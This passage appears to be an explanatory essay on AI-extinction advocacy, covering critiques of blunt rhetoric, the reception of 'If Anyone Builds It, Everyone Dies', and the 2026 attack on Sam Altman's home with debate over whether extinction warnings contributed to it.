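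Barnett thinks the sentence can still mislead. It omits that delay is also a gamble, because people will die of ordinary diseases that AI could have cured if it had come sooner. The word "selfishly" suggests that OpenAI's work must be bad for others, although selfish people often do useful things, as Jeff Bezos did by building Amazon. And the speaker's main reason may be something else, such as the belief that future generations matter more than people alive now. A listener who cares mostly about living people would want to know that, because he might accept the gamble.

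In that case the speaker has substituted one concern for another, just as a lobbyist does when she talks about scams. But the speaker's sentence sounds brave, and listeners tend to assume that someone who says something so harsh is holding nothing back, which makes the substitution harder to notice.

Barnett overstates his case when he says that delay gambles with everyone's life *equally*, because ordinary deaths leave other people alive and extinction doesn't. His guess about motives also doesn't fit everyone. MIRI wants legislators to understand that their own children would die, and a speaker with that fear has no need to mention future generations. Barnett's wider complaint also covered talk of job losses, and someone replied that people who raise such worries usually mean them. But blunt speakers can use Barnett's example to check their own claims by asking whether they would change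 their minds if the thing they are denouncing stopped. For example, someone who would oppose OpenAI just as much if its leaders were selfless should leave out the word "selfishly".

### Who has heard of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on *The New York Times* Best Seller list of October 5, 2025. Stephen Marche's review in the same newspaper compared it to a Scientology manual, but *The New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best books, and David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Even hostile reviews include the title, which states the book's claim, so many more people have seen the claim than have read the argument for it.

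Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. Soares also toured with the book and spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco the next month. The meeting with Sanders shows that bluntness hadn't kept MIRI from being taken seriously, but not that he accepted MIRI's conclusion. Four months later he was proposing that the public own shares in AI companies, which is far from shutting them down.

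ControlAI keeps a count of the legislators its briefings have won over, but no similar count exists for the book. ControlAI had begun winning over British lawmakers before the book came out, so the book can't explain all of the change in what politicians are willing to say.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, had traveled there to kill the head of an AI company. Authorities say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down.

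Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press report *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (WTOP News, 2026). He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. His lawyer said he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis. By July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*. The judge had set a preliminary hearing for August 19, and none of the charges had yet been proved in court.

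According to court filings, Moreno-Gama warned in his writings of "impending extinction". Officials say he also threatened Altman and other AI executives in one document. If that is accurate, fear of extinction was part of his stated motive. We still wouldn't know where he got the idea, or whether he would have attacked someone over a different idea without it.

Transformer suggests a connection to the movement's messages. It imagines a radicalized young man who believes that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and who might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. It also says the attack may be a "foreseeable consequence" of warning about extinction before building a broad political movement. This is the writer's inference, and the article gives no evidence that Moreno-Gama had read the book. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's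 House* (2026) reports that Altman thought a critical *New Yorker* profile of him might have played a role.

The same Transformer article also makes the opposing argument. Climate activists have told the public for decades that civilization is at stake, and oil executives haven't faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. This is reassuring about most listeners but weaker evidence about a very small number of unstable ones. The comparison is also limited because warnings about AI name fewer companies and a much nearer date.

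A single case can't establish how much the messages contributed. If they did contribute, people who believe them would have reason to say clearly what the warning doesn't justify. They wouldn't necessarily have to keep quiet, since a warning can be true and still be dangerous to some who hear it. The book's argument helps here, because it applies to anyone who builds the technology, and stopping one company leaves every other company free to build the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a ban, and they ask ordinary readers to talk to people, protest and vote.

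Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. It had found no explicit calls to violence in his messages on its chat server, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

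The movement had faced a clearer case the year before, soon after the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. Podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' labs to "burn them down". Transformer reports that the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut AI down.
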